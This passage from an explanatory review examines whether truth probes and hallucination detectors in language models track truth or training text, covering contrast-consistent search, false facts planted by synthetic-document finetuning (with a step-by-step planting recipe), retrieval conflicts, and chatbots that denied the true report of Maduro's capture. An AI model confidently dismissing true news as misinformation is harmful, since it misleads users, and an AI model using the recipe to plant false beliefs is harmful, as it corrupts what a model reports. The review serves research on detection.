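| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors degrade much less than the models' answers do. This holds for the recall tasks. On the exams, it depends on whether the loss is measured relative to chance, which is 25% accuracy on four-option questions and an AUROC of 0.5. In science, both measures lose about half of their margin over chance, with accuracy falling from 36 points above chance to 17 and AUROC from 0.30 above chance to 0.16.

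A difference between the tasks may explain why recall declined only mildly in Datta and colleagues' study, while translation did more damage in the previous one. Haller and colleagues supplied the statements, so their probes had to separate true from false even where the model might not recognise the fact in French. Datta and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Signs of missing knowledge may still be detectable in Bengali. Detecting them would help to catch errors, but would not show that the classifier can recognise a truth in an unfamiliar form.

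The classifiers also needed training examples in the language being tested. One that used the model's attention scores and was trained on English examples about capital cities had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English, but only about 0.62 in German and between 0.52 and 0.56 in the other three languages. With training examples from all five languages, it reached 0.72 in German and 0.67 to 0.71 in the others, close to the results of classifiers trained on each language separately. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on English alone wasn't enough to detect it. Classifiers based on internal signals beat semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in every language.

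### Separating truth from likelihood

A probe may lose accuracy on odd text for reasons other than measuring how likely the text is. To test whether probes measure likelihood, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" in 2023. It contains 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on it learns to tell likely endings from unlikely ones, without any labels for truth.

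Likelihood alone can't account for what truth probes detect. If it could, the "likely" probe should have done about as well as they did, but it did so only where truth and likelihood are closely correlated. For statements about what a Spanish word means in English, the correlation is 0.95. Adding "not" to these statements makes it negative, as it does for the statements about cities, and brings it to −0.89. On datasets with such a reversal, the "likely" probe did worse than chance. In the larger models, by contrast, a probe trained on true and false comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95% accuracy.

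Marks and Tegmark also added a probe's direction to the activations while the model processed false statements, and measured how far this moved the model towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as strongly as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The "likely" direction scored 0.70, which is surprisingly high for a probe that classifies truth badly. But they ran this test on the Spanish vocabulary statements, where likelihood and truth are hardest to tell apart.

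Besides likelihood, a probe can pick up a sentence's grammatical form instead of its truth. The early-layer probes that failed on negated statements mainly detected whether a sentence was affirmative or negated. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 7, a direction that depends on this difference accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. They also found that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on whether the model can recall the answer or has to work it out. A probe placed where recalled facts are readable could therefore be too early for claims that the model has to work out, which would include most new results.

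### When the context calls for a falsehood

A familiar truth can also be unexpected because of what came before it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to separate literal truth from what a user expects. They placed ordinary true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so "Paris is in France" breaks the instruction. They call this test "expectation-inverted" and count its true statements as lies.

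Under this scoring, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked expectations would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths in Llama-3.3-70B scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. The same probes transferred well among five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A one-sentence instruction made a well-performing probe nearly useless, even though the statements were simple and familiar.

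The reverse experiment suggests that the model still represented truth. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary ones, meaning it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 72% of pairs. Its training labels had marked false statements as honest, so we would expect this result if the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly warns that a score below chance does not by itself show that a model no longer represents truth.

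Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. They take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on one kind of statement often misses the general ones. But this result is limited evidence about unexpected truths, because the probe was trained to rate "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as dishonest after the instruction to pretend. It learned whether a statement fits what the situation calls for, which helps catch lies but is not the same as literal truth.

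Their interventions support the same conclusion. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. So a direction can predict truth across many datasets even if the model doesn't rely on it to answer.

### Truth or what people would believe

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false might learn to detect what is true, or it might learn to detect what a person would believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, about how to find out what a model knows when people can't check the answer. Both kinds of probe give the same outputs wherever the labellers are right, so no amount of correctly labelled data can show which one has been trained.

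Testing on more labelled data can even favour the wrong probe. Suppose people are mistaken about 10 of 1,000 test statements, and the labels reflect their beliefs. A probe that perfectly tracks those beliefs scores 100%, while one that perfectly tracks the truth scores only 99%. The two probes differ only on the statements people are mistaken about. Some of these may be falsehoods that people accept, but only truths that people reject can show whether a probe would flag a correct discovery as false. Scoring such a test requires establishing the truth independently of the labellers' judgement.

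Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from being "commonly believed", because they used simple, uncontroversial statements. Ying and colleagues' results on fiction give a mild reason for concern. Probes trained on facts about the world also rated statements such as "Peter Pan can fly" as true, although they are true only in the story. A probe that measured agreement with accepted accounts would do the same, but the model may simply understand that the sentence is about a story.

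One possible escape is to train without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe that gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

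The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero, which pushes the probe towards confident answers. The method often worked well with few examples, which the paper describes as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth also meet these conditions. If h is any yes-or-no property of a question, equal to 1 or 0, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero. The probe is therefore optimal even if h only records whether the question contains a certain word.

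In practice, label-free probes also picked up features other than truth. Researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained the probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. In a subtler version, earlier examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then predicted the wrong answers she would give about new companies.

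Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could succeed in the explicit case by checking whether two words in the prompt match, so these 2023 experiments don't prove that the models represented Alice's beliefs. But they expect capable models to represent what various groups believe, because that helps to predict what those groups write. Such beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge, so a search for consistency could find them instead. Training a probe with labels keeps it from picking up the random words, but it requires correct human labels even for models that can answer questions that people can't.

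### Beliefs that people have given up

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) includes claims on which human belief has changed. Its statements are based on 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical characters of past eras. Each persona has 120 statements in each category. One category contains falsehoods that the person would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Another contains falsehoods on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

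A truth probe on Llama-3.3-70B gave once-believed falsehoods an average score of −1.10, close to the −0.97 it gave other falsehoods. Truths that the personas would have accepted averaged +0.41. The model's training text probably includes many old works that assert the once-believed claims, so a probe that responded only to how often people had asserted something should have scored them higher than the other falsehoods. A separate probe told the two kinds of falsehood apart with 95.2% accuracy, so the model did encode the difference, but this probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's.

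Telling the model to play the persona did lower the truth probe's scores in every category, but less for falsehoods that the persona would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues compare categories instead of using absolute scores, partly because the chat format alone shifts the scores. A detector with one fixed threshold doesn't adjust for such shifts, so the surrounding conversation could cause it to flag true statements.

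The closest test of how the probe treats a rejected discovery uses statements that are true today but that people in the persona's time would have denied, such as germ theory before the 1850s. The probe scored these statements 0.24 lower on average than truths the persona would have accepted, but with 15 personas the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that the probe treats the two alike. The topics in the two categories did not match. The comparison also used layer 30, and Sturgeon and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that a probe trained on plain text does no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when applied to statements in the chat format.

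Even a cleaner version of the test could only rule out that the probe follows past beliefs. Doctors once rejected germ theory, but textbooks now teach it and any labeller today would mark it true, so a probe that followed present-day opinion would also pass.

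## False and true facts planted by further training

Researchers can train a model further on text they write themselves, which lets them control what the training text contains without changing what is true. This gives them a substitute for tests they can't run, such as trying a truth probe on germ theory before doctors accepted it. They can plant either a falsehood or a truth that is new to the model. A probe that follows truth should reject the falsehood and accept the truth, whereas a probe that follows the training text should accept both. A probe that penalises anything surprising might reject both.

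In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They wanted to know whether a model treats planted claims like knowledge from its original training, because some safety experiments need a model with a particular false belief.

### How to plant a fact

Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on documents that another model has written, worked best. Slocum and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Rowan Wang and others.

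1. **Describe a world.** Several paragraphs describe a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
2. **Generate documents.** A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. Each fact gets 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens.
3. **Add ordinary text.** The researchers put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.
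4. **Train.** The model learns to predict this text, as in pretraining, but the training changes only a small set of added weights.

The planted claims affect answers to questions that don't mention them. One planted claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, and a model trained on it used the higher temperature in related tasks. Longer reasoning rarely undid the effect. In one example, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F. If a model gave the planted answer in every sample, its semantic entropy would be zero.

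Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to vary their apparent credibility, citing well-known institutions, invented ones or none, but the model accepted the claims about equally often in each case. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more.

They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible each one was before planting.

| Class | Example of a planted falsehood | Relation to the original training text |
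|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | Assad's regime in Syria crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing contradicts it |

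Planting worked better for claims to which the original model already assigned a higher probability. The probability it assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success.

The after-cutoff class is unusual because the true account was often less plausible than the false one. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of Assad's regime, and planted accounts in which these events had not happened. Even before this training, the model tended to favour the false accounts.

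### An ordinary truth probe

Slocum and colleagues first tested an ordinary linear probe. They trained it on layer 35 of the altered model, using 200 true and false answers to questions about which category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. None of these questions concerned a planted fact. The probe also worked well on the simple statements from Marks and Tegmark.

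They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each planted fact, pairing each question once with the planted answer and once with the true one. The planting counted as successful on a question only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the true answer as false. The success rate was high for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones.

Every success on this measure includes a true statement wrongly flagged as false. After a model has trained on 40,000 documents in which Johnson turned LIV Golf down, the true statement that he joined contradicts most of what the model has read on the subject. A correct discovery that overturns the literature would do the same, and this result suggests that a probe would often reject it.

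The egregious facts do not show that the probe tracks truth rather than the balance of old and new training text, because most of the training text matches the truth for these facts. For example, the original training text must have contained the inverse-square law of gravity many times, so a probe that tracked the balance of text could also classify the inverse-cube law as false.

In a blog post about the study, Slocum and colleagues interpret a probe's errors on planted falsehoods as a sign that the model really believes them. On that view, the probe correctly detects what the model has learned, and the error comes from the training text. Whether they are right matters for interpreting the model, but a user who relies on the probe to catch false statements gets the wrong answer either way.

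However, the probe's output can also change without further training. When Slocum and colleagues put a persuasive case for the false claim in the prompt, the ordinary probe again rated most of the false claims as true. Yet the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the finetuned models usually maintained it. The probe was less reliable on statements written as chat exchanges, where the success rate was more moderate and was high even for the original model.

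### A probe trained on planted facts

The ordinary probe was not trained on any planted facts, so it might have missed some difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they left untouched. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on true and false statements about the other 59, labelled by what is actually true, and tested it on the one left out. If the probe still classifies a planted falsehood as true, no single direction that works for the other topics also identifies that falsehood.

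This probe caught most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five from before the cutoff.

The probe may have classified these after-cutoff claims as true because the model had trained on thousands of documents that supported them, or because the claims were already more plausible than the truth before that training. Testing the same probe on after-cutoff falsehoods that nobody had planted would help distinguish these explanations.

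The planted truths are the closest this experiment comes to correct new answers. Slocum and colleagues say the probe recognised them as true with high accuracy, but give no number in the text. So the probe did not reject facts merely because the model had learned them late or from synthetic documents.

That result is encouraging but narrow, because when the probe scored one planted truth, its training examples included the other 19, all labelled true. People who build hallucination detectors will rarely have a comparable set of truths new to the model. The ordinary probe had no such examples, and all the planted facts in its test were false, so the study doesn't show whether an ordinary probe accepts new truths.

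Slocum and colleagues also repeated the stricter test without the planted truths. Every planted claim in the training examples was then false, so the probe could do well by detecting traces of synthetic training. It caught more of the falsehoods from before the cutoff, although two of the five still often passed as true. All the falsehoods from after the cutoff passed as true again. With only five facts in a class, the improvement may come from a single fact.

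This second version suggests how a detector could learn to flag new truths. If all 20 planted claims are false, any trace of synthetic training is also a sign of falsehood. Adding 20 planted truths makes that sign unreliable, because half of the planted claims are then true. A probe trained without them could mistake a newly planted truth for a falsehood, unless it also detects truth itself. A hallucination detector could make the same mistake if its training examples include many strange falsehoods but no strange truths.

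### Normality and surprise

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the stricter probe detects. This tool breaks a model's activations down into many features, each tending to respond to one recognisable kind of text. The researchers trained a probe on the same 60 topics, measured how closely its direction matched each feature, and examined the 20 strongest matches by hand. The table lists some of them. A positive number means the feature points towards "true".

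| What the feature responds to | Match with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.358 |
| Statistically normal or majority cases | +0.343 |
| True/false labels and other classifications | +0.330 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.308 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.289 |
| Hypothetical scenarios that defy physics | −0.262 |

The normality feature matches the probe almost as strongly as the feature for false claims does, but with the opposite sign. If a probe relies on the normality feature, a correct claim could score lower because it is unusual.

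Slocum and colleagues suspect a quirk of their synthetic documents, which used words that express surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. The quirk also affected the model's behaviour. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, the model often named the planted fact. They caution that a probe that exploits this quirk doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim.

The quirk doesn't fully explain the result. The same procedure produced the documents about true facts, so they may also have contained many words of surprise. The normality feature would separate planted falsehoods from planted truths only if surprise were more common in the documents about falsehoods. That is possible, since the model that wrote them probably recognised many of the claims as false, but the comparison with web text doesn't test it.

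The explanation would matter outside the experiment because scientists also describe real discoveries as surprising. A probe that learned to associate surprise with falsehood could score a correct discovery lower than a routine result. But the list comes from a probe trained partly on planted falsehoods, and it shows only which features point in a similar direction, not how much each one changes a particular statement's score. An ordinary probe trained on statements about cities may depend much less on normality. The previous section's experiments with likely and unlikely text also showed that likelihood alone can't account for what truth probes detect.

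### Facts placed in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different facts, mostly false, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on false facts that were not covered in training.

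In 9% of its answers to simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This share rose to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

Behaviour alone can't show whether the model internally treats the fact as true or only acts as if it does. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would make the model more likely to write. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Unlike a truth probe, this method needs no statements labelled true or false. The table gives the average count just after the model has processed the fact in the tag.

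| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | False facts planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True fact | 0.010 |

A false fact that Sutradhar and Roger planted by finetuning gave almost the same count as a true fact in the original model. This supports, with a different kind of measurement, Slocum and colleagues' finding that the signal of falsehood largely disappears once the training text supports the claim. The bottom two rows extend the result to false facts the model had never trained on, since it had only learned to accept what the tag contains.

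Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case the training had changed the activations too much for the original lens to interpret, and got much the same result. But the training also weakened the signal outside the tag. With simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark in an untagged prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so a detector based on this signal would miss more ordinary falsehoods too.

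A low count doesn't show that the model holds a belief firmly either. Sutradhar and Roger challenged the model twice about each tagged fact. Before any extra training to stop it from citing the prompt, the model maintained the false fact in 47% of conversations, but how often it maintained a fact was essentially unrelated to that fact's count.

The experiment is weaker evidence about new truths. Each true fact was the counterpart of a false one, and most of the facts were not about events after the cutoff, so the original model could already have learned many of the truths. Its low count for them may reflect that familiarity. The tagging method worked less well on after-cutoff facts, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt instead of presenting them as its own knowledge. By contrast, when falsehoods were planted with synthetic documents, those about events after the cutoff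 were the hardest for Slocum and colleagues' probe to detect. The method used to plant an unfamiliar claim therefore affects how the model handles it.

### How artificial planted facts are

A planted fact may differ from one a model learned in the usual way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that finetuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. The experiments covered 33 finetuned models, 20 of them with planted false facts. An automated investigator that could examine the changes was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, and according to the paper, narrowly finetuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

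Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data in their main experiments but left it out for the stricter test to save compute. The probe in that test may therefore have had more traces of the training to detect, although training one model on 40 subjects at once probably left weaker traces than training it on one.

Planting a falsehood can also affect how a model treats unrelated claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, such as the mineral olivine and an invented mineral called orrenite. In the original model, the average probability of "real" was 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones, but this gap fell to 0.620 in models with one planted false fact. The gap narrowed because the average probability that an invented thing was real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while confidence in real things did not fall.

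A smaller study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, found a different side effect. It applied truth probes to 40 straightforward true and false statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China." In Llama-3 8B, the true statements scored 0.90 on average before a falsehood was planted and between 0.70 and 0.83 afterwards, depending on the falsehood. The false statements stayed below 0.05. An application with a strict threshold could therefore wrongly flag some ordinary truths. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the main change was that false statements scored higher.

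A shift to an unfamiliar kind of text, rather than the falsehoods, may have caused this effect. Finetuning the larger model on two sets of ordinary dialogue barely changed the scores, but finetuning it on mathematical text also lowered the average score for true statements, to 0.80.

The traces left by synthetic training should make planted falsehoods easier to detect. They therefore can't explain why Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe missed the after-cutoff falsehoods, but they could explain part of its success on the others. So the misses support the claim that a probe can follow training text or plausibility more strongly than the successes support the claim that the model still represents the truth.

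*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't assume a model believes a fact they have planted, and that checking this is as hard as checking any of its other beliefs. This makes it hard to tell whether a probe detects the model's beliefs or some other effect of the training. The problem matters less for counting how often a detector wrongly flags true statements, since the researchers know which statements are true and what the added documents contain.

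The planted truths differ from a real discovery most in the amount of text supporting them. Each had 40,000 documents, whereas a discovery that a model has just made has none. The true answers that the planted documents contradicted may therefore be the most relevant statements in these experiments. The ordinary probe rejected many of them, but the model had also learned to reject them. A model that reaches a correct new result by its own reasoning may have evidence for it that these models lacked.

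## True news from after a model's training

Breaking news is a more natural test than planted facts. The statements are true but absent from the training data, and sometimes that data makes them look unlikely. For example, the United States attacked Venezuela early on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported the operation the same day.

Within hours of the raid, Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that sensational claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. According to the AI critic Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

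Two products had therefore flagged a true report as made up. Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy* describes an earlier case. In a Washington Post test in July 2024, ChatGPT labelled reports of the shooting at a Trump rally as misinformation five hours after it happened.

### Why the chatbots missed it

Wired called the denials expected behaviour for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, and an automated router determines which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson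 told Wired that its system had marked Barrett's question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power to answer it.

Marcus blames the models themselves, which he describes as inevitably stuck in the past. But he also reports that the problem was gone a couple of hours later, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. If so, the Tow Center's retest can't show how the unpatched router behaves. Both explanations may be partly right, with the cutoff accounting for the model's missing record of the raid and the router for the lack of a search that supplied one. Neither justifies a flat denial, because having no record of the raid is only grounds for saying "I can't confirm this".

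Some suspicion was reasonable, since PolitiFact found AI-generated images of the aftermath of Maduro's capture spreading online, including one of soldiers escorting him. A detector that flagged every dramatic claim about him would have caught that image, but it would also have flagged the true report of his capture.

Models are poor at recognising when a question concerns events after their cutoff, so they can't be relied on to flag such questions themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but the model claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Conversely, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onwards. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was in that month, it produced information about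 a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. Flagging every answer about events after a model's stated cutoff would therefore also flag some facts the model has learned.

### What the signals would do with ten answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the raid ten times, and each time the chatbot either denies the capture or searches and reports it. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

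| Denials | Correct reports | Semantic entropy (nats) | Self-consistency of the correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Ten identical denials get the best possible entropy score. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the warning appears only in the second row, where some of the answers are correct. A majority vote in that row would also discard the four correct reports. The warning is of some use because it shows that the chatbot searches inconsistently, but it applies to the correct reports as much as to the denials.

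Semantic entropy might not group all real denials as one answer. Perplexity's denial added that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", and the method could treat this detail as a different meaning, as it did with the BSkyB launch date.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) sorts hallucinations by cause and takes a similar view of errors that stem from wrong knowledge. A model can make such errors confidently and consistently, so uncertainty is a weak signal and comparison with outside evidence is the most direct test. P(True) provides no outside evidence, because the same model judges its own answer. A truth probe may not help either, since Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe always missed planted falsehoods about events after the cutoff.

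### When supplied text contradicts memory

When a chatbot does search, the results go into the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The results may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on such conflicts, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news and facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question from memory, then again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one.

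The news questions came from Associated Press articles published in March 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly from memory and 97.1% when given the right article. Across all subjects, when only the document was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 90.3% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. Accepting true news is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise it as true.

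These news items were also easier to accept than Maduro's capture. They were about numbers, such as a basketball player's points in a final, and a model is unlikely to give any one number a high probability. GPT-4o's answers from memory had an average probability of 0.47 for news, compared with 0.82 for drug doses. Wu and colleagues found that models accepted a document less often when their own answer had a higher probability, and when the document's answer was further from it. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It accepted the correct figure of 30 mg and a false one of 45 mg, but not a false one of 300 mg. Wu and colleagues created their extreme values by altering correct ones, so it was sensible to reject them, and the test provides little evidence about how models treat reports that are both extreme and true.

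A real search returns several documents. Adding four related documents lowered accuracy on the news questions from 97.1% to 92.4% for GPT-4o and from 96.6% to 85.3% for Claude Opus.

Estimates of how often models rely on memory over the text they are given vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In the first, from 2021, models kept to memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the second, from 2024, models followed fluent text that contradicted their memory 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models rely more on memory when the supplied text is less plausible, which would make them less likely to accept surprising news.

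In *DYNAMICQA* (2024), the semantic entropy of a model's answers before it saw a text had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far the text shifted them. This seems to conflict with the link that Wu and colleagues found, but they used the probability of a single answer instead of the spread over meanings. How much a fact changes over time was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.27. Text shifted the answers less for changeable facts, which are what news is mostly about, such as who governs a country.

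### How a document changes the score

A correct source usually lowers the hallucination score, but so do many documents that don't help. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two 7-billion-parameter models, with and without documents. The table shows Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, before and after the model received a relevant document. Their formula averages negative log-probabilities over the groups without rescaling, so values can exceed the 2.30 nats in the earlier examples.

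| Effect on the answer | Without document | With document |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 4.68 | 3.11 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.88 | 3.05 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.83 | 3.69 |
| Stayed wrong | 4.39 | 4.11 |

The second row is the closest to true news that corrects a model's memory, and it shows the largest fall in entropy. Semantic entropy is therefore unlikely to wrongly flag the answer once a model has the right article and accepts it. The danger is that a wrong answer will look reliable, because entropy also fell by 1.14 when the answer changed from right to wrong. Even irrelevant documents lowered average entropy, from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama 2 and from 5.66 to 3.73 for Mistral, although Llama 2's entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 where an irrelevant document left its answer unchanged.

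Wu and colleagues saw a similar shift in token probabilities, which were spread almost evenly over the whole range without a document but clustered near the top with one. They tried using these probabilities to choose between the two answers, returning to the model's unaided answer whenever its probability ranked at a higher percentile than that of the answer with the document. This rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, mostly by rejecting false documents. But the rate at which the model kept a wrong answer despite a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%, so a filter against false text can also block true news.

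Soudani and colleagues instead correct the uncertainty score by checking the answer against the document. In two versions of their method, they multiply the score by

1.20 − 0.05a − 0.05b − 0.90c,

where a is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, b is the document's support for the old answer and c is its support for the new one. For a correct report that overturns the model's memory, a and b are near 0 and c is near 1, so the multiplier is about 0.30. For a denial that the model repeats despite a contrary article, a is 1 and the others are 0, so it is 1.15. On PopQA, with documents from an ordinary search system, the better of these versions raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.638 to 0.725.

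The method assumes that the document is correct. It also can't help the discrete variant of semantic entropy in the Maduro example, because ten identical denials score zero and multiplying zero gives zero.

Other methods, such as *ERA* (2026), use the conflict between memory and retrieved text as a proxy for hallucination. *ERA* gives each source a total weight of 1, split between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". It then multiplies each source's "supported" weight by the other's "unsupported" weight and adds the two products. Suppose an article on the raid gives 0.9 to "supported" and 0.1 to "uncertain". If memory gives 0.8 to "unsupported" and 0.2 to "uncertain", the conflict is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If memory gives only 0.2 to "unsupported" and 0.8 to "uncertain", the conflict is 0.18. A detector of this kind would be most likely to flag true news when the model's memory strongly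 contradicts it.

### Faithful to a source or true

Comparing an answer with a document tests whether the answer is faithful to the document, not whether it is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a claim faithful if the retrieved text entails it, and factual if established, verifiable knowledge supports it. They object that existing detectors often confuse the two and label true statements as hallucinations when the retrieved text doesn't contain them. After the raid, an old encyclopedia entry would have supported the false claim that Maduro still governed Venezuela, but not a correct report of his capture.

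*ReDeEP* (2024) uses a model's internals to measure how much an answer draws on the supplied text and how much on stored knowledge, then combines the two measurements in a regression. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), *ReDeEP* treats hallucination as a result of copying too little from the text and relying too much on stored knowledge. A correct report copied from a news article would therefore probably get a low hallucination score. If the search returns an outdated article and the model instead gives a correct fact from memory, the score would probably be high.

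*RAGognizer* (2026) shows how much such detectors depend on having a text to compare answers with. Its detector, trained on answers to questions with supplied text, had an AUROC of 0.938 when the text contradicted the model's memory, so a conflict need not confuse a detector that uses the text as its reference. Without a text, its AUROC was 0.693. The best detector without a text, at 0.723, was trained to treat the model's stored knowledge as the main reference, and it would have no stored knowledge to use for an event after the cutoff.

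Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method called FRANQ that estimates truth by considering both possibilities:

P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) · P(true if unfaithful).

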